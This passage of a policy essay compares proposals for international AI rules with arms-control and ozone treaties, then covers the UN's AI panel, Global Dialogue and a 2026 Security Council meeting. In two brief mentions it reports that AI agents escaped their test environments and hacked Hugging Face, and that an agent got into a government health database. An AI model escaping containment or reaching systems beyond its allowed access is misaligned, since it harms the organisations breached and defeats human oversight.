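Even for training, AI has nothing as stable as a significant quantity. The amount of plutonium in a bomb depends on physics and hasn't changed much since 1945, but the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls as methods improve. If the requirement halved every year, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 300 in five years. Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each reduction would bring more companies with less dangerous business under the rules.

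Zaidi and Dafoe also note that states ran the early nuclear programmes, while private firms lead in AI. This difference may matter less than it seems, because IAEA inspectors already work in privately owned nuclear plants and governments can oblige companies to let them in. AI's commercial value is a bigger obstacle. Atomic energy had no commercial customers in 1946, while AI companies already serve a large part of the economy and would fight any inspection that slowed them down or exposed their methods.

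A more serious problem is that a model can acquire a dangerous skill without producing any signal that outsiders can detect. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground and releases radioactive particles, and a network of about 300 stations monitors for both. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear verification works because experts can check physical measurements against objective standards. The study of AI models' inner workings has not yet produced evidence that experts would all accept. Inspectors might be able to confirm how many chips a company used to train a model and still not know what the model can do.

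Once a country can retaliate after any attack, extra warheads add little, so it gains little more from secret cheating than from restraint. Zaidi and Dafoe see no such point of diminishing returns for AI, and its absence would leave less time to detect a violation.

An AI agreement may be easier to reach in one way than a nuclear agreement was in 1946. The United States then had a nuclear monopoly, which lasted four years, and nobody could design stages for an agreement that left both sides safe. The American lead in AI is only months, so two countries with advanced models could at least give up similar things at the same time.

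Baker is cautiously optimistic. States worried about secrets in the nuclear case too, yet nearly all disclosed where their nuclear power facilities were, and the superpowers told each other where their missiles were based. By a rough calculation, inspecting large data centres would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards, or less. But Baker's conclusion depends on preparation, above all on ways to check chips without exposing the data on them. Engineers still have to develop these methods, though proposals for an AI inspectorate generally assume them.

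Advocates of AI controls interpret this history differently. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, attributes the failure of the Baruch Plan to states' reluctance to give up sovereignty. That reluctance can't fully explain the failure, because many of the same states later let foreign inspectors into their reactors and missile bases, once the terms no longer required one side to make itself vulnerable before the other. In *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), the blogger Signore Galilei suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly, a view that fits the record better.

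Baker likewise recommends starting with a limited system that governments can strengthen later, because every strong nuclear system grew out of a weaker one. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only some facilities, and the superpowers tried inspections on medium-range missiles before extending them to long-range ones. But this approach is slow. Forty years passed between the founding of the IAEA and the Additional Protocol, and only the discovery in Iraq persuaded governments that they needed one.

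## The treaties on biological weapons, chemical weapons and the ozone layer

The United States, Russia and China have also joined three treaties outside the nuclear field that work in very different ways. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 lets inspectors enter almost any building in a member state, at least on paper. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, made it expensive to stay out.

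### A ban without inspectors

In November 1969 the United States announced it was ending its biological weapons programme, whatever other countries did. It destroyed its stocks over the next few years. Britain, which had also given up its programme, proposed a treaty. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971 and then helped write the final text, as Leitenberg recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*.

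The Biological Weapons Convention forbids states to develop, make or keep germs and toxins in types or amounts that have no peaceful justification. A state may therefore keep a flask of anthrax to develop vaccines but not to make weapons. A state that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The United States could accept such a weak treaty because it had already decided that it didn't need biological weapons. Germs act slowly and unpredictably, and a country with thousands of nuclear warheads has other ways to deter an attack.

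The Soviet government drew a different conclusion and began a huge expansion of its own programme as it was signing the convention. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes the programme as by far the largest and most sophisticated in any country. In 2014 testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives, Leitenberg counted 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities. Some belonged to the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, and others to Biopreparat, a new organisation that was civilian in name only.

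In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American intelligence agencies suspected the truth but could not prove it. Western governments began to learn how big the Soviet biological weapons programme was only in 1989, when a senior scientist from its Biopreparat agency defected to Britain. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, ordered an end to the programme in 1992, though work seems to have continued afterwards.

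It took about 14 years to expose the programme after the convention came into force in 1975. The agreement survived because American restraint had never depended on Soviet restraint, even though the cheating formula implies that a delay that long should have destroyed it. Leitenberg also asked former Soviet officials and scientists whether an American disinformation campaign had influenced the decision to cheat, and concluded that it had not.

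The United States stayed in the convention because it thought it could do without the weapons banned. No government thinks that about frontier AI, so a general limit on AI would lack this condition. A narrow ban on AI-made biological weapons, which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants states to adopt, may avoid this problem. Most governments have little use for such weapons and might give them up without much proof that others had done the same. But the Soviet case suggests that a great power could be an exception.

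### Why the United States rejected inspections

In 1993 a group of government experts listed 21 possible ways of checking compliance, some on site and some from a distance. Negotiators then spent six and a half years on a binding protocol with declarations and visits. By July 2001 the chairman had a 218-page compromise text. Pearson, Dando and Sims write in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol* that statements on behalf of more than 50 of the roughly 55 participating states had backed it as the basis for a final deal.

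The United States then rejected the protocol. In the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), the American negotiator Donald Mahley said that no amendment could save the text. His main argument was that the relevant facilities were too many, and changed too often, to list reliably. Almost any sizeable biology laboratory could be turned to weapons work, and the United States alone had thousands of potentially relevant facilities, perhaps tens of thousands. States would therefore declare a nearly random selection of sites, and inspectors would visit a random selection of those, mostly in countries with large biotechnology industries and little interest in germ warfare.

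Mahley thought visits would also do harm. The capacity of a fermentation plant can reveal how large a market its owner expects, and the layout of a production line can itself be a trade secret. If a company covered equipment to protect such secrets, a competitor or a hostile government could accuse it of hiding weapons. The United States had the largest declared biodefence programme and did not want to disclose its findings. Within weeks, The New York Times reported that American agencies had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and a small germ plant made from commercial parts, both for defensive research.

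This is a worse form of the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe, because with missiles, more openness at least gave more certainty. Mahley said American officials had also studied the most intrusive inspections physically possible and found that even these would not give useful or complete information.

The argument about counting is strong, but it applies mostly to small programmes. A programme the size of the Soviet one, which had dozens of plants and an anthrax outbreak beside one of them, would have been much harder to hide from inspectors with a right to investigate. The American delegation also went further than its case required. *United States Rejects Protocol* (Rissanen, 2001) reported that the delegation had rejected both the draft and any further negotiation on such an agreement.

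The protocol might have failed anyway. Some governments wanted the Western countries to end their joint export controls on biological equipment in return, and the United States and its allies would not have agreed. Still, a democracy rejected the protocol in the end, for reasons that any country with a leading industry could repeat about AI.

### The latest talks in Geneva

Since 2001 the Biological Weapons Convention has relied mainly on voluntary reports about laboratories and outbreaks. A record 117 states sent one in 2025 (CBW Events, 2025), still fewer than two-thirds of the members. In 2022 Russia used the convention's complaints procedure to accuse the United States of running weapons laboratories in Ukraine, and the Security Council voted the complaint down.

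In 2022 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group to strengthen the treaty and asked the group to finish by the end of 2025 if possible, but it did not. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) gives a day-by-day account of the penultimate session, in August 2026. The chairman, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, opened by mentioning recent reports of scientists using AI to design viruses unknown in nature. Delegates then refused to confirm in public several paragraphs they had accepted in private, and on the first afternoon Meyer told them to go home and decide whether they wanted to be serious.

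By the end of the week they had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 percent of the text. That figure overstates their progress, because agreement on each paragraph lapses if the whole report fails, and the group works by consensus, so any one state can block the report. The remaining disputes are old. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) singles out technology transfer, where some states want easier access to biological materials and equipment, while others insist on their right to refuse an export.

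Democracies and autocracies have both raised objections, and democracies have also disagreed with each other. Iran and Russia raised objections in recent sessions, and in August the United States questioned the words "legally binding" in the passage on verification. It also opposed letting donors that are not member states pay into a fund for poorer members. The Netherlands objected to this position, which would exclude the European Union as a donor. The United States also wanted to delete a reference to the Tianjin guidelines for scientists, which are named after a Chinese city. Iran and the United States both asked for more time on another paragraph.

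The last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, and a conference of all members will consider the report in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding". Even a deal would not bring inspectors soon, because the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) would leave verification to another working group. That group would also decide by consensus and would report to the review conference after next, due in 2032.

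A treaty without verification is quicker to sign, but adding inspectors later gives every state with something to protect another chance to refuse them. AI models will probably be very different by then.

### How chemical inspections work

The Chemical Weapons Convention has had inspectors since it came into force in 1997. They work for the Hague-based Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has 193 member states. Egypt and North Korea never signed the convention, and Israel signed but did not ratify it.

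A new member must declare any chemical weapons and the factories that made them, then destroy both while inspectors watch. It must also declare much of its civilian chemical industry. The convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains agents such as sarin and mustard gas, which have almost no other use, and a state may hold a total of no more than one tonne of them for research and protection. Schedule 2 contains weapons ingredients that have modest commercial uses. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which was used as a poison gas in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. Many large plants that make other organic chemicals must also report, because they could switch to making weapons.

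Routine inspections check these declarations. A Schedule 2 plant gets at least 48 hours' notice and a visit of up to four days; a Schedule 3 plant gets five days' notice and a visit of one day. The OPCW has some 5,000 industrial sites to cover and carries out around 240 inspections of them a year, so it picks many sites partly at random and visits the more dangerous ones more often.

Challenge inspections are meant for undeclared sites. Any member can demand one anywhere on another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's executive council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous or abusive. The accused state therefore needs a large majority to keep inspectors out, whereas a veto would let it block them alone.

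The inspected state must get at least 12 hours' warning before the team lands, and it can then take up to 108 hours to let the team into the site. This total of five days may be too short to remove every trace of nerve agent from a factory, because residues soak into concrete and seals. But someone hiding a forbidden AI model could copy it elsewhere and wipe the machines in an afternoon.

Once inside, inspectors work under "managed access". The host may cover equipment, switch off computer screens and limit the team to rooms chosen at random, but it must then make a reasonable effort to show in some other way that it is complying. Inspectors also analyse samples on site where they can. To check compliance without learning the company's recipe, they can set the instrument to a blinded mode, which reports only whether a sample contains a chemical on the OPCW's lists.

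Chemical companies helped to design the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules and let governments run trial inspections at their plants. The convention barred members from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members from 2000. American manufacturers lobbied the Senate to ratify it in 1997, partly because they feared the ban would lose them customers if the United States stayed out.

Mahley explained in 2001 why this system could not be copied for biology. Dangerous chemicals are toxic and corrosive, so companies make them in a limited number of plants with recognisable equipment, and an undeclared plant of that kind is suspicious in itself. Training a frontier model in a conspicuous data centre resembles chemistry in this respect, but adapting a downloaded model is more like biology, because thousands of ordinary sites could do it. Inspectors do not yet have a dependable equivalent of the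 blinded instrument for either activity.

### Stockpiles and breaches

Eight states declared about 72,300 tonnes of chemical weapons. Russia declared around 40,000 tonnes and finished destroying them in September 2017. The United States had about 28,000 tonnes and finished in July 2023, more than eleven years after the final deadline, mainly because burning or neutralising nerve agent safely near towns was slow and unpopular. Inspectors verified the destruction of all the declared weapons. China had declared only a small past programme, and the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance* records more than 500 inspections there by 2024.

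Chemical weapons had lost much of their military value, which made a ban easier. Soldiers with masks and protective suits can survive a gas attack, and both superpowers had better ways to win a battle. The worst breaches of the ban since then have involved victims without any protection.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus and the United States threatened air strikes. Bashar al-Assad's government declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals at 26 locations. The OPCW had reason to suspect around 100 more locations, according to Newsday (2026). Its investigators later found that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks on the village of Latamenah in 2017, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. Syria and Russia denied that the government had ever used chemical weapons.

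In April 2021 OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had done this to any member. The Oman Observer reported 87 votes in favour and 15 against, with 34 abstentions. Russia, China and Iran voted with Syria. Syria could have blocked the decision alone under the consensus rule of the biological talks, but the OPCW can act on a two-thirds majority of those voting. The penalty was mild, and it did not make Assad open the hidden sites.

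After rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, the new government let inspectors into the sites. In May 2026 the OPCW announced that they had found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, and its executive council restored Syria's vote in July. OPCW teams confirmed the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in August, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Shatta (2026), in *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*, reported the destruction of a first chemical missile on 26 November.

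Nuclear inspectors in Iraq before 1991 did not know what they were missing, but inspectors in Syria said for years that its chemical weapons declaration had gaps. Detection in Syria worked fairly well, but enforcement failed because a permanent member of the Security Council protected Syria.

Russia has also been a violator. In 2018 Russian agents used Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union, against the former spy Sergei Skripal in the English city of Salisbury, and a local woman later died. The opposition leader Alexei Navalny survived a similar poisoning in 2020. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* reported that the US State Department had concluded that Russia kept an undeclared chemical programme. In 2024 the department accused Russian troops of using the choking agent chloropicrin in Ukraine. Russia denies all of this. In February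 2026 European governments concluded that poison had killed Navalny in a Russian prison two years earlier. Stricker (2026), of the hawkish Foundation for Defense of Democracies, called for inspections of suspect Russian sites and, if Russia refused, the suspension of its vote.

No state has requested a challenge inspection, in Russia or anywhere else. An accuser has to risk exposing its intelligence sources, and if the inspectors find nothing, the accused will claim to be innocent. A few grams of nerve agent are also easy to move within five days. The convention has removed tonnes of weapons from arsenals, but it has been much less effective at stopping a government from keeping enough to murder someone. Small quantities may matter more for AI, because a single stolen or hidden copy of a model can do whatever the original could.

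### How the ozone treaty made joining worthwhile

The Montreal Protocol controls chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and similar gases, which companies once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. The gases drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. Every UN member has joined the treaty, and together they have phased out about 99 percent of the gases it controls.

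Cutting CFCs was worthwhile for the United States even if no other country did so. In a 1988 study, its Environmental Protection Agency estimated the costs at $21 billion and the benefits of acting unilaterally, largely fewer deaths from skin cancer, at more than $1.3 trillion. The case was weaker for poorer countries, which had barely begun to buy refrigerators and had caused little of the damage compared with rich countries.

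The protocol gave countries with low CFC use a ten-year grace period. In 1990 the members added a fund, paid for by rich countries, to cover the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. The fund has since provided more than $4 billion. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992, after both had refused to join without such help.

Members also stopped trading CFCs, and later products containing them, with countries outside the treaty. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett argued that these restrictions changed countries' incentives to join. In a simplified example in the spirit of his argument, ten identical countries decide whether to join a treaty without trade restrictions. A country that joins spends 6 units to replace its CFCs, and its cuts give every country, including itself, 1 unit of benefit. If *j* others have joined, a country gets *j* +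 1 − 6, or *j* − 5, by joining and *j* by staying out. Each country is therefore always 5 units better off staying out, even though all ten would get 4 each if everyone joined and nothing if nobody did.

Now suppose members stop trading with non-members, and each lost trading partner lowers a country's payoff by 1 unit. A non-member loses *j* partners, so its payoff falls to *j* − *j* = 0. A member loses its trade with the 9 − *j* non-members, so its payoff becomes *j* − 5 − (9 − *j*) = 2*j* − 14.

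| Other countries in the treaty | Join, free trade | Stay out, free trade | Join, trade limits | Stay out, trade limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 0 | −14 | 0 |
| 3 | −2 | 3 | −8 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | −2 | 0 |
| 7 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 9 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 0 |

A country is indifferent between joining and staying out when seven others have joined. Once eight or nine have joined, it loses by staying out, so the last countries join without anyone forcing them. When fewer than seven have joined, the trade limits make joining even less attractive than it would be without them, so the early members need protection. The Montreal negotiators gave them some protection by preventing the treaty from taking effect until at least 11 states, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption of the controlled chemicals, had ratified it.

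The turning point also depends on the size of the trade loss. If a country lost only half a unit for each trading partner, the turning point would be 9.5. There are only nine other countries, so a country would always be better off staying out.

Substitutes for CFCs made the ozone treaty cheaper to join. DuPont, the American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, said in 1986 that it could have alternatives ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. It soon supported a phase-out, and a ban on CFCs helped to sell the alternatives.

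Compliance with the ozone treaty was imperfect. Russia missed its 1996 deadline for phasing out CFCs and closed its plants only after foreign donors paid for the closures. After 2012, emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, began to rise again. *Increase in CFC-11 Emissions from Eastern China* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) traced 40 to 60 percent of the increase to that region, using air measurements from South Korea and Japan. China then tightened enforcement, and emissions fell. The violation could be detected without inspectors entering Chinese factories, though exposing it took about six years.

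AI development leaves no such trace in the air, and the other conditions apply only partly to AI. A grace period and a fund could suit countries that want access to AI but have no frontier laboratories. Substitutes are harder to imagine. DuPont could stop selling CFCs and still sell other refrigerants, but a company that stops building stronger models gives up the product its investors are funding, unless safer systems sell just as well.

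Restricting advanced chips to members could replace the trade limits. But if the ten countries in the example split into two camps of five, each member of a five-country treaty would get −6 and do better by leaving. The threat of exclusion also works only on a country that would regain access by joining. American export controls already deny China the best chips, so China would lose little by staying out unless the United States offered to lift the controls for members.

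## The United Nations as a forum for AI rules

All 193 members of the United Nations can take part in its talks on AI, which makes those talks the broadest on the subject. The UN already has these members, while the ozone treaty had to attract its own and drew in every country by putting those outside it at an economic disadvantage. However, no state has accepted a legal duty about AI in the UN talks.

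Most of the UN's work on AI has come from the General Assembly, where every state has one vote and resolutions on subjects like AI are only recommendations. The Security Council can make decisions that bind every state, as long as at least nine of its 15 members vote in favour and none of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) vetoes them.

### From two resolutions to two institutions

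In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American draft resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, which urged governments not to use AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law. More than 120 states co-sponsored it, including China. China followed in July with a resolution on helping developing countries build AI skills and infrastructure, and the United States was among more than 140 co-sponsors. The Chinese resolution also called for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment, wording that fits Beijing's complaints about American export controls. The Assembly adopted both resolutions without a vote. Neither covered military AI or created a way to check governments' compliance, so each power could support the other's resolution while giving up almost nothing.

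For a while, the United States got credit for its leadership in AI governance. In *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*, Britain's deputy ambassador, James Kariuki, thanked it for that leadership when it convened a Security Council meeting on AI in December 2024.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, convened an advisory body on AI in 2023. In September 2024 all member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on technology (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). The compact promised a scientific panel on AI and a regular meeting of governments. The General Assembly created both on 26 August 2025 through Resolution 79/325, naming them the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

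That resolution also passed by consensus, so the Trump administration did not force a vote. A month later, the United States and China reacted to it very differently. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the UN would not dictate American AI policy, according to the Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*. The next day, China's deputy foreign minister called the resolution a significant step forward in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs* (Ma, 2025).

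### How the panel works

The secretary-general issues an open call for candidates and proposes 40, and the General Assembly appoints them for three years. No more than two can share a nationality or an employer. They serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The first pair are the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

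The panel reviews existing research and publishes a report every year, with shorter briefs in between. Its reports are supposed to help governments make policy without telling them what to choose. The panel's mandate does not cover military AI. The panel also has no right to enter a laboratory or demand data from a company, so it could not verify an agreement if states reached one.

People often compare the UN's AI panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, sets out the differences in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations.

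| | AI panel | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 40 members, whom the General Assembly appoints | Hundreds of authors, many of them government nominees |
| Governments' part in the reports | No right to approve them | Help to set the questions, review drafts and approve the summary |
| Time between main reports | One year | Six to seven years |
| Rules of procedure | The founding resolution does not explain who sets them | A meeting of all member governments sets them |

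Developing countries wanted governments to have some say in running the AI panel and a bigger part in nominating its experts. Richer countries fiercely opposed any way for governments to influence the panel, and they largely won. Almost everyone agreed that the panel should be independent of big technology companies, but Oweke points out that four of its 40 members work mainly for American ones.

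The AI panel's design is faster than the IPCC's and probably better for AI, but it lacks one political benefit. A government that has approved an IPCC summary of climate science finds it harder to dismiss that summary later, and no government has approved anything in the AI panel's reports. However, requiring approval would have let any government hold up a sentence it disliked, perhaps about surveillance, and AI changes too fast for the IPCC's seven-year cycle. The AI panel first met in March 2026 and published its first report on 1 July. In September it described an incident only two months old, in which AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped from their test environments and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

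### The vote on the members

In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the 40 members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay, whose government is close to Trump's, voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. European and Asian allies of the United States voted in favour, as did China and Russia.

The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. The delegate added that the United States would not give up authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence to promote their own kind of surveillance society.

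That objection is weak when applied to this panel, because a group that summarises research and may not prescribe policy takes no authority from the United States. The panel has two American members and two Chinese members. The worry makes more sense if the panel is a first step towards a body that does set rules. The 134 countries in Oweke's bloc, which usually speaks as "the Group of 77 and China", make up more than two-thirds of the UN's members. If they voted together, they could pass any resolution in the Assembly without Western votes. Such a resolution would not bind the United States, but it could shape the laws of countries where American companies want to sell.

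### What the panel found

The panel's *Preliminary Report* warns chiefly that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It covers seven areas, including the economy, security, human rights and child safety.

It also describes a problem of timing. Governments need evidence to regulate AI well, but if they wait until it is conclusive, they may be too late to use it. The ozone negotiators faced a milder version of this problem. They signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had confirmed what was causing the hole over Antarctica, then tightened the limits as the evidence came in. That worked because they already knew which gases to restrict. With AI, a government that acts early could easily restrict the wrong thing, and a panel that isn't allowed to recommend policies can't tell it which risk to address first.

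The panel also depends on other people's research, much of which companies fund. Oweke argues that this funding favours commercial uses over studies of AI's effects on society. The panel may therefore have the least research to draw on for the subjects on which governments most need independent advice.

### The first Dialogue

The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, less than a week after the report came out. More than 4,200 people attended, from nearly 170 states as well as companies, universities and campaign groups, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). Earlier forums, such as the G7 group of rich democracies, were much more exclusive.

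The meeting produced no agreement, so there was nothing yet to comply with. Its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published a summary in September. They wrote that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance" (quoted in Center on International Cooperation, *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI*, 2026).

Human rights got less attention than in the American resolution of 2024. The 2025 resolution lists them among the Dialogue's subjects, but EJIL: Talk! found that the joint statement of the Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Neither did the statements of Türkiye, Japan or a group of states that promotes help with AI skills. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay referred to human rights law.

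Democratic and authoritarian states do not divide cleanly on this. Japan is a democracy, and Uruguay belongs to the Group of 77. A group may also leave out a phrase without opposing it, because a statement on behalf of more than a hundred governments tends to include only what all of them will accept. But the omission is convenient for governments that use AI to watch their own people. The 2024 resolution calls on them not to use systems that violate human rights, and if most delegations discuss other subjects, few will ask whether those governments have stopped using such systems.

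Most delegations focused on access. EJIL: Talk! identifies universal access to AI technology, along with the ability to govern its use, as the theme most likely to lead to real commitments. The United States and China both have a reason to go along with this, since each wants other countries to use its models. The statements offered very little on how to keep AI from becoming a threat to peace.

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with the ambassadors of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis as co-chairs. Their job is harder than their predecessors' because, besides running the meeting, they have to get governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance. Those understandings will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. Even if the co-chairs succeed, the result will be soft law, which sets priorities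 but creates no legal duties.

### Why France went to the Security Council

The Security Council discussed AI at meetings convened by Britain in July 2023 and the United States in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). It discussed AI again in September 2025, under South Korea's presidency. France, which held the presidency in September 2026, convened the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The meeting took place on 23 September, during the annual gathering of world leaders in New York.

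The Council deals with threats to international peace and security, so France had to show that frontier AI is one. It argued that AI gives more people access to expertise in cyber operations, biology and chemistry, which can be used for peaceful or harmful ends. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reported that Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age. According to Xinhua, Barrot said that AI should not develop faster than people's ability to understand and control its risks, and that states should write the rules together within the UN.

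Liberia, an elected member of the Council, made the argument more broadly. Its ambassador, Lewis Brown, said that any technology affecting warfare, sovereignty and geopolitical stability was "squarely within the purview of the Council", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). His criterion would cover many technologies. France's version is narrower and easier to defend, because the Council has acted on this kind of danger before. In 2004 it ordered every state to pass laws keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups.

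### What the experts and companies asked for

Bengio described three threats: catastrophic misuse, loss of control over AI systems, and concentration of power. To address them, he proposed a common definition of an AI incident, a shared way to report incidents, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* that Bengio also called for governments to license frontier AI.

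Bengio rejected the argument, often made by companies, that they cannot slow down because their rivals won't. He said that the race "is not a law of nature" and that the companies had chosen it. Each company could slow down, but that would not make the others follow. If their situation resembles a stag hunt, each needs assurance that the others will slow down too, and a licensing system would provide some because it would apply to all of them.

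Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the Council that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Altman asked for common standards for measuring the capabilities and risks of frontier models, fast and accurate incident reporting, and secure channels for governments, technical experts and operators of critical infrastructure to share warnings. Altman added that companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can keep it safe. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics, which suggested that better reporting was already needed.

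Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a three-part proposal, which Xinhua reported:

1. Narrow agreements that every country can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.
2. Evaluation and verification systems, so that states can assess what frontier models are capable of and check that others are keeping their commitments.
3. Common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, with a system for notifying other states of incidents that matter to global security.

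The first part is the easiest to imagine as law. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids states to make biological weapons, with or without AI, so a new agreement would mainly need to require governments to stop companies from helping private groups make them. The Security Council's 2004 resolution did much the same for weapons materials. The third part is mostly technical. Laboratories already run tests of this kind and would lose little by adopting a common set, though governments would still have to agree on what counts as a serious incident.

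The second part is by far the hardest, because inspectors still lack a dependable way to test a model without exposing its owner's secrets. It also matters most, because without it the ban in the first part would depend on trust, as the Biological Weapons Convention does.

Nothing in the three parts would itself slow the development of stronger models. Stokel-Walker reported that Amodei had urged developers shortly before the meeting to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow down until safety work and independent oversight catch up, and that Altman was among the idea's supporters. In Xinhua's account, neither asked the Council to require it.

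Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, was more worried about secrecy. Delangue called for companies to share full records of what their agents do, warned against fear-based stories about AI, and said the greatest danger was an imbalance of AI power between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. To address this, Delangue proposed more open-source AI. Hugging Face stands to benefit from that proposal because its business depends on people sharing models. Companies with closed models likewise stand to benefit from standards they already nearly meet.

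### How the powers answered

Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said that worries about controlling AI were no reason to pause its development "or to constrain it with new global governance structure", ABC News reported. International dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation. Borenstein and Peltz (2026) reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* that, the day before Kratsios spoke, Trump had said the United States would reject efforts to control "superintelligence", the administration's term for AI in general.

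The United States is open to talks but opposes a permanent structure that gives other states a say over its companies. Xi was on his way to Washington as the Council met, and within days the United States and China had agreed on their channel for AI incidents.

Fu Cong, China's ambassador, took nearly the opposite position. According to Xinhua, Fu said that AI was the common wealth of humanity and should not become a game for rich countries and rich people. Fu argued that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, that developing countries should have a louder voice, and that states should soon form a global framework with broad support. Fu also criticised exclusive "small circles" that force countries to choose sides, a clear reference to American technology alliances. Fu invited states to join China's new AI organisation in Shanghai.

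This understandably appeals to countries that cannot buy the best chips, and it requires very little of China. Fu said that every state has the right to choose its own AI technology, and named no limit that a Chinese laboratory would have to respect. China did call for technology companies to accept public regulation and oversight, as The News International noted, but Chinese companies are already required to do so.

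Russia was wary of the Council itself. Its deputy ambassador, Alexander Repkin, said that Western states were over-represented there and might impose a self-serving approach in order to strengthen their lead in AI, according to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI. He preferred specialised forums, such as the UN's information security mechanism for discussing AI-enabled cyberattacks and the Geneva talks for autonomous weapons. Russia did not object in principle to wider talks on AI, as long as they were between governments and worked by consensus. It wanted each state to decide for itself what human control means in practice.

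Repkin had a point about representation, since Africa and Latin America have no permanent seats on the Security Council. But Russia has a veto, so the West could not impose anything on it through the Council. Requiring consensus in the specialised forums would give Russia the same protection, and would also let every other state block rules.

The meeting was a briefing, and the Council adopted no rules. It could adopt them only if the United States, China and Russia all allowed it, and the American speaker ruled out a new governance structure. A narrow order about terrorists and AI-made weapons would probably have the best chance of adoption. Fu called for firm action against the misuse of AI by terrorists and criminals, and American officials have asked for much the same in talks with Beijing.

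### Whether a forum for everyone can do more than talk

The main argument for including every country is that all of them are exposed to the risks. A country with no frontier laboratory can still suffer an attack by an AI agent or lose jobs to AI. The United Nations presents the Dialogue as a way to make governance reflect the priorities of all nations, "not just the most technologically advanced". Governments evidently want to be heard, as 128 of 194 speakers raised AI in the General Assembly's debate of September 2026, compared with five in 2022.

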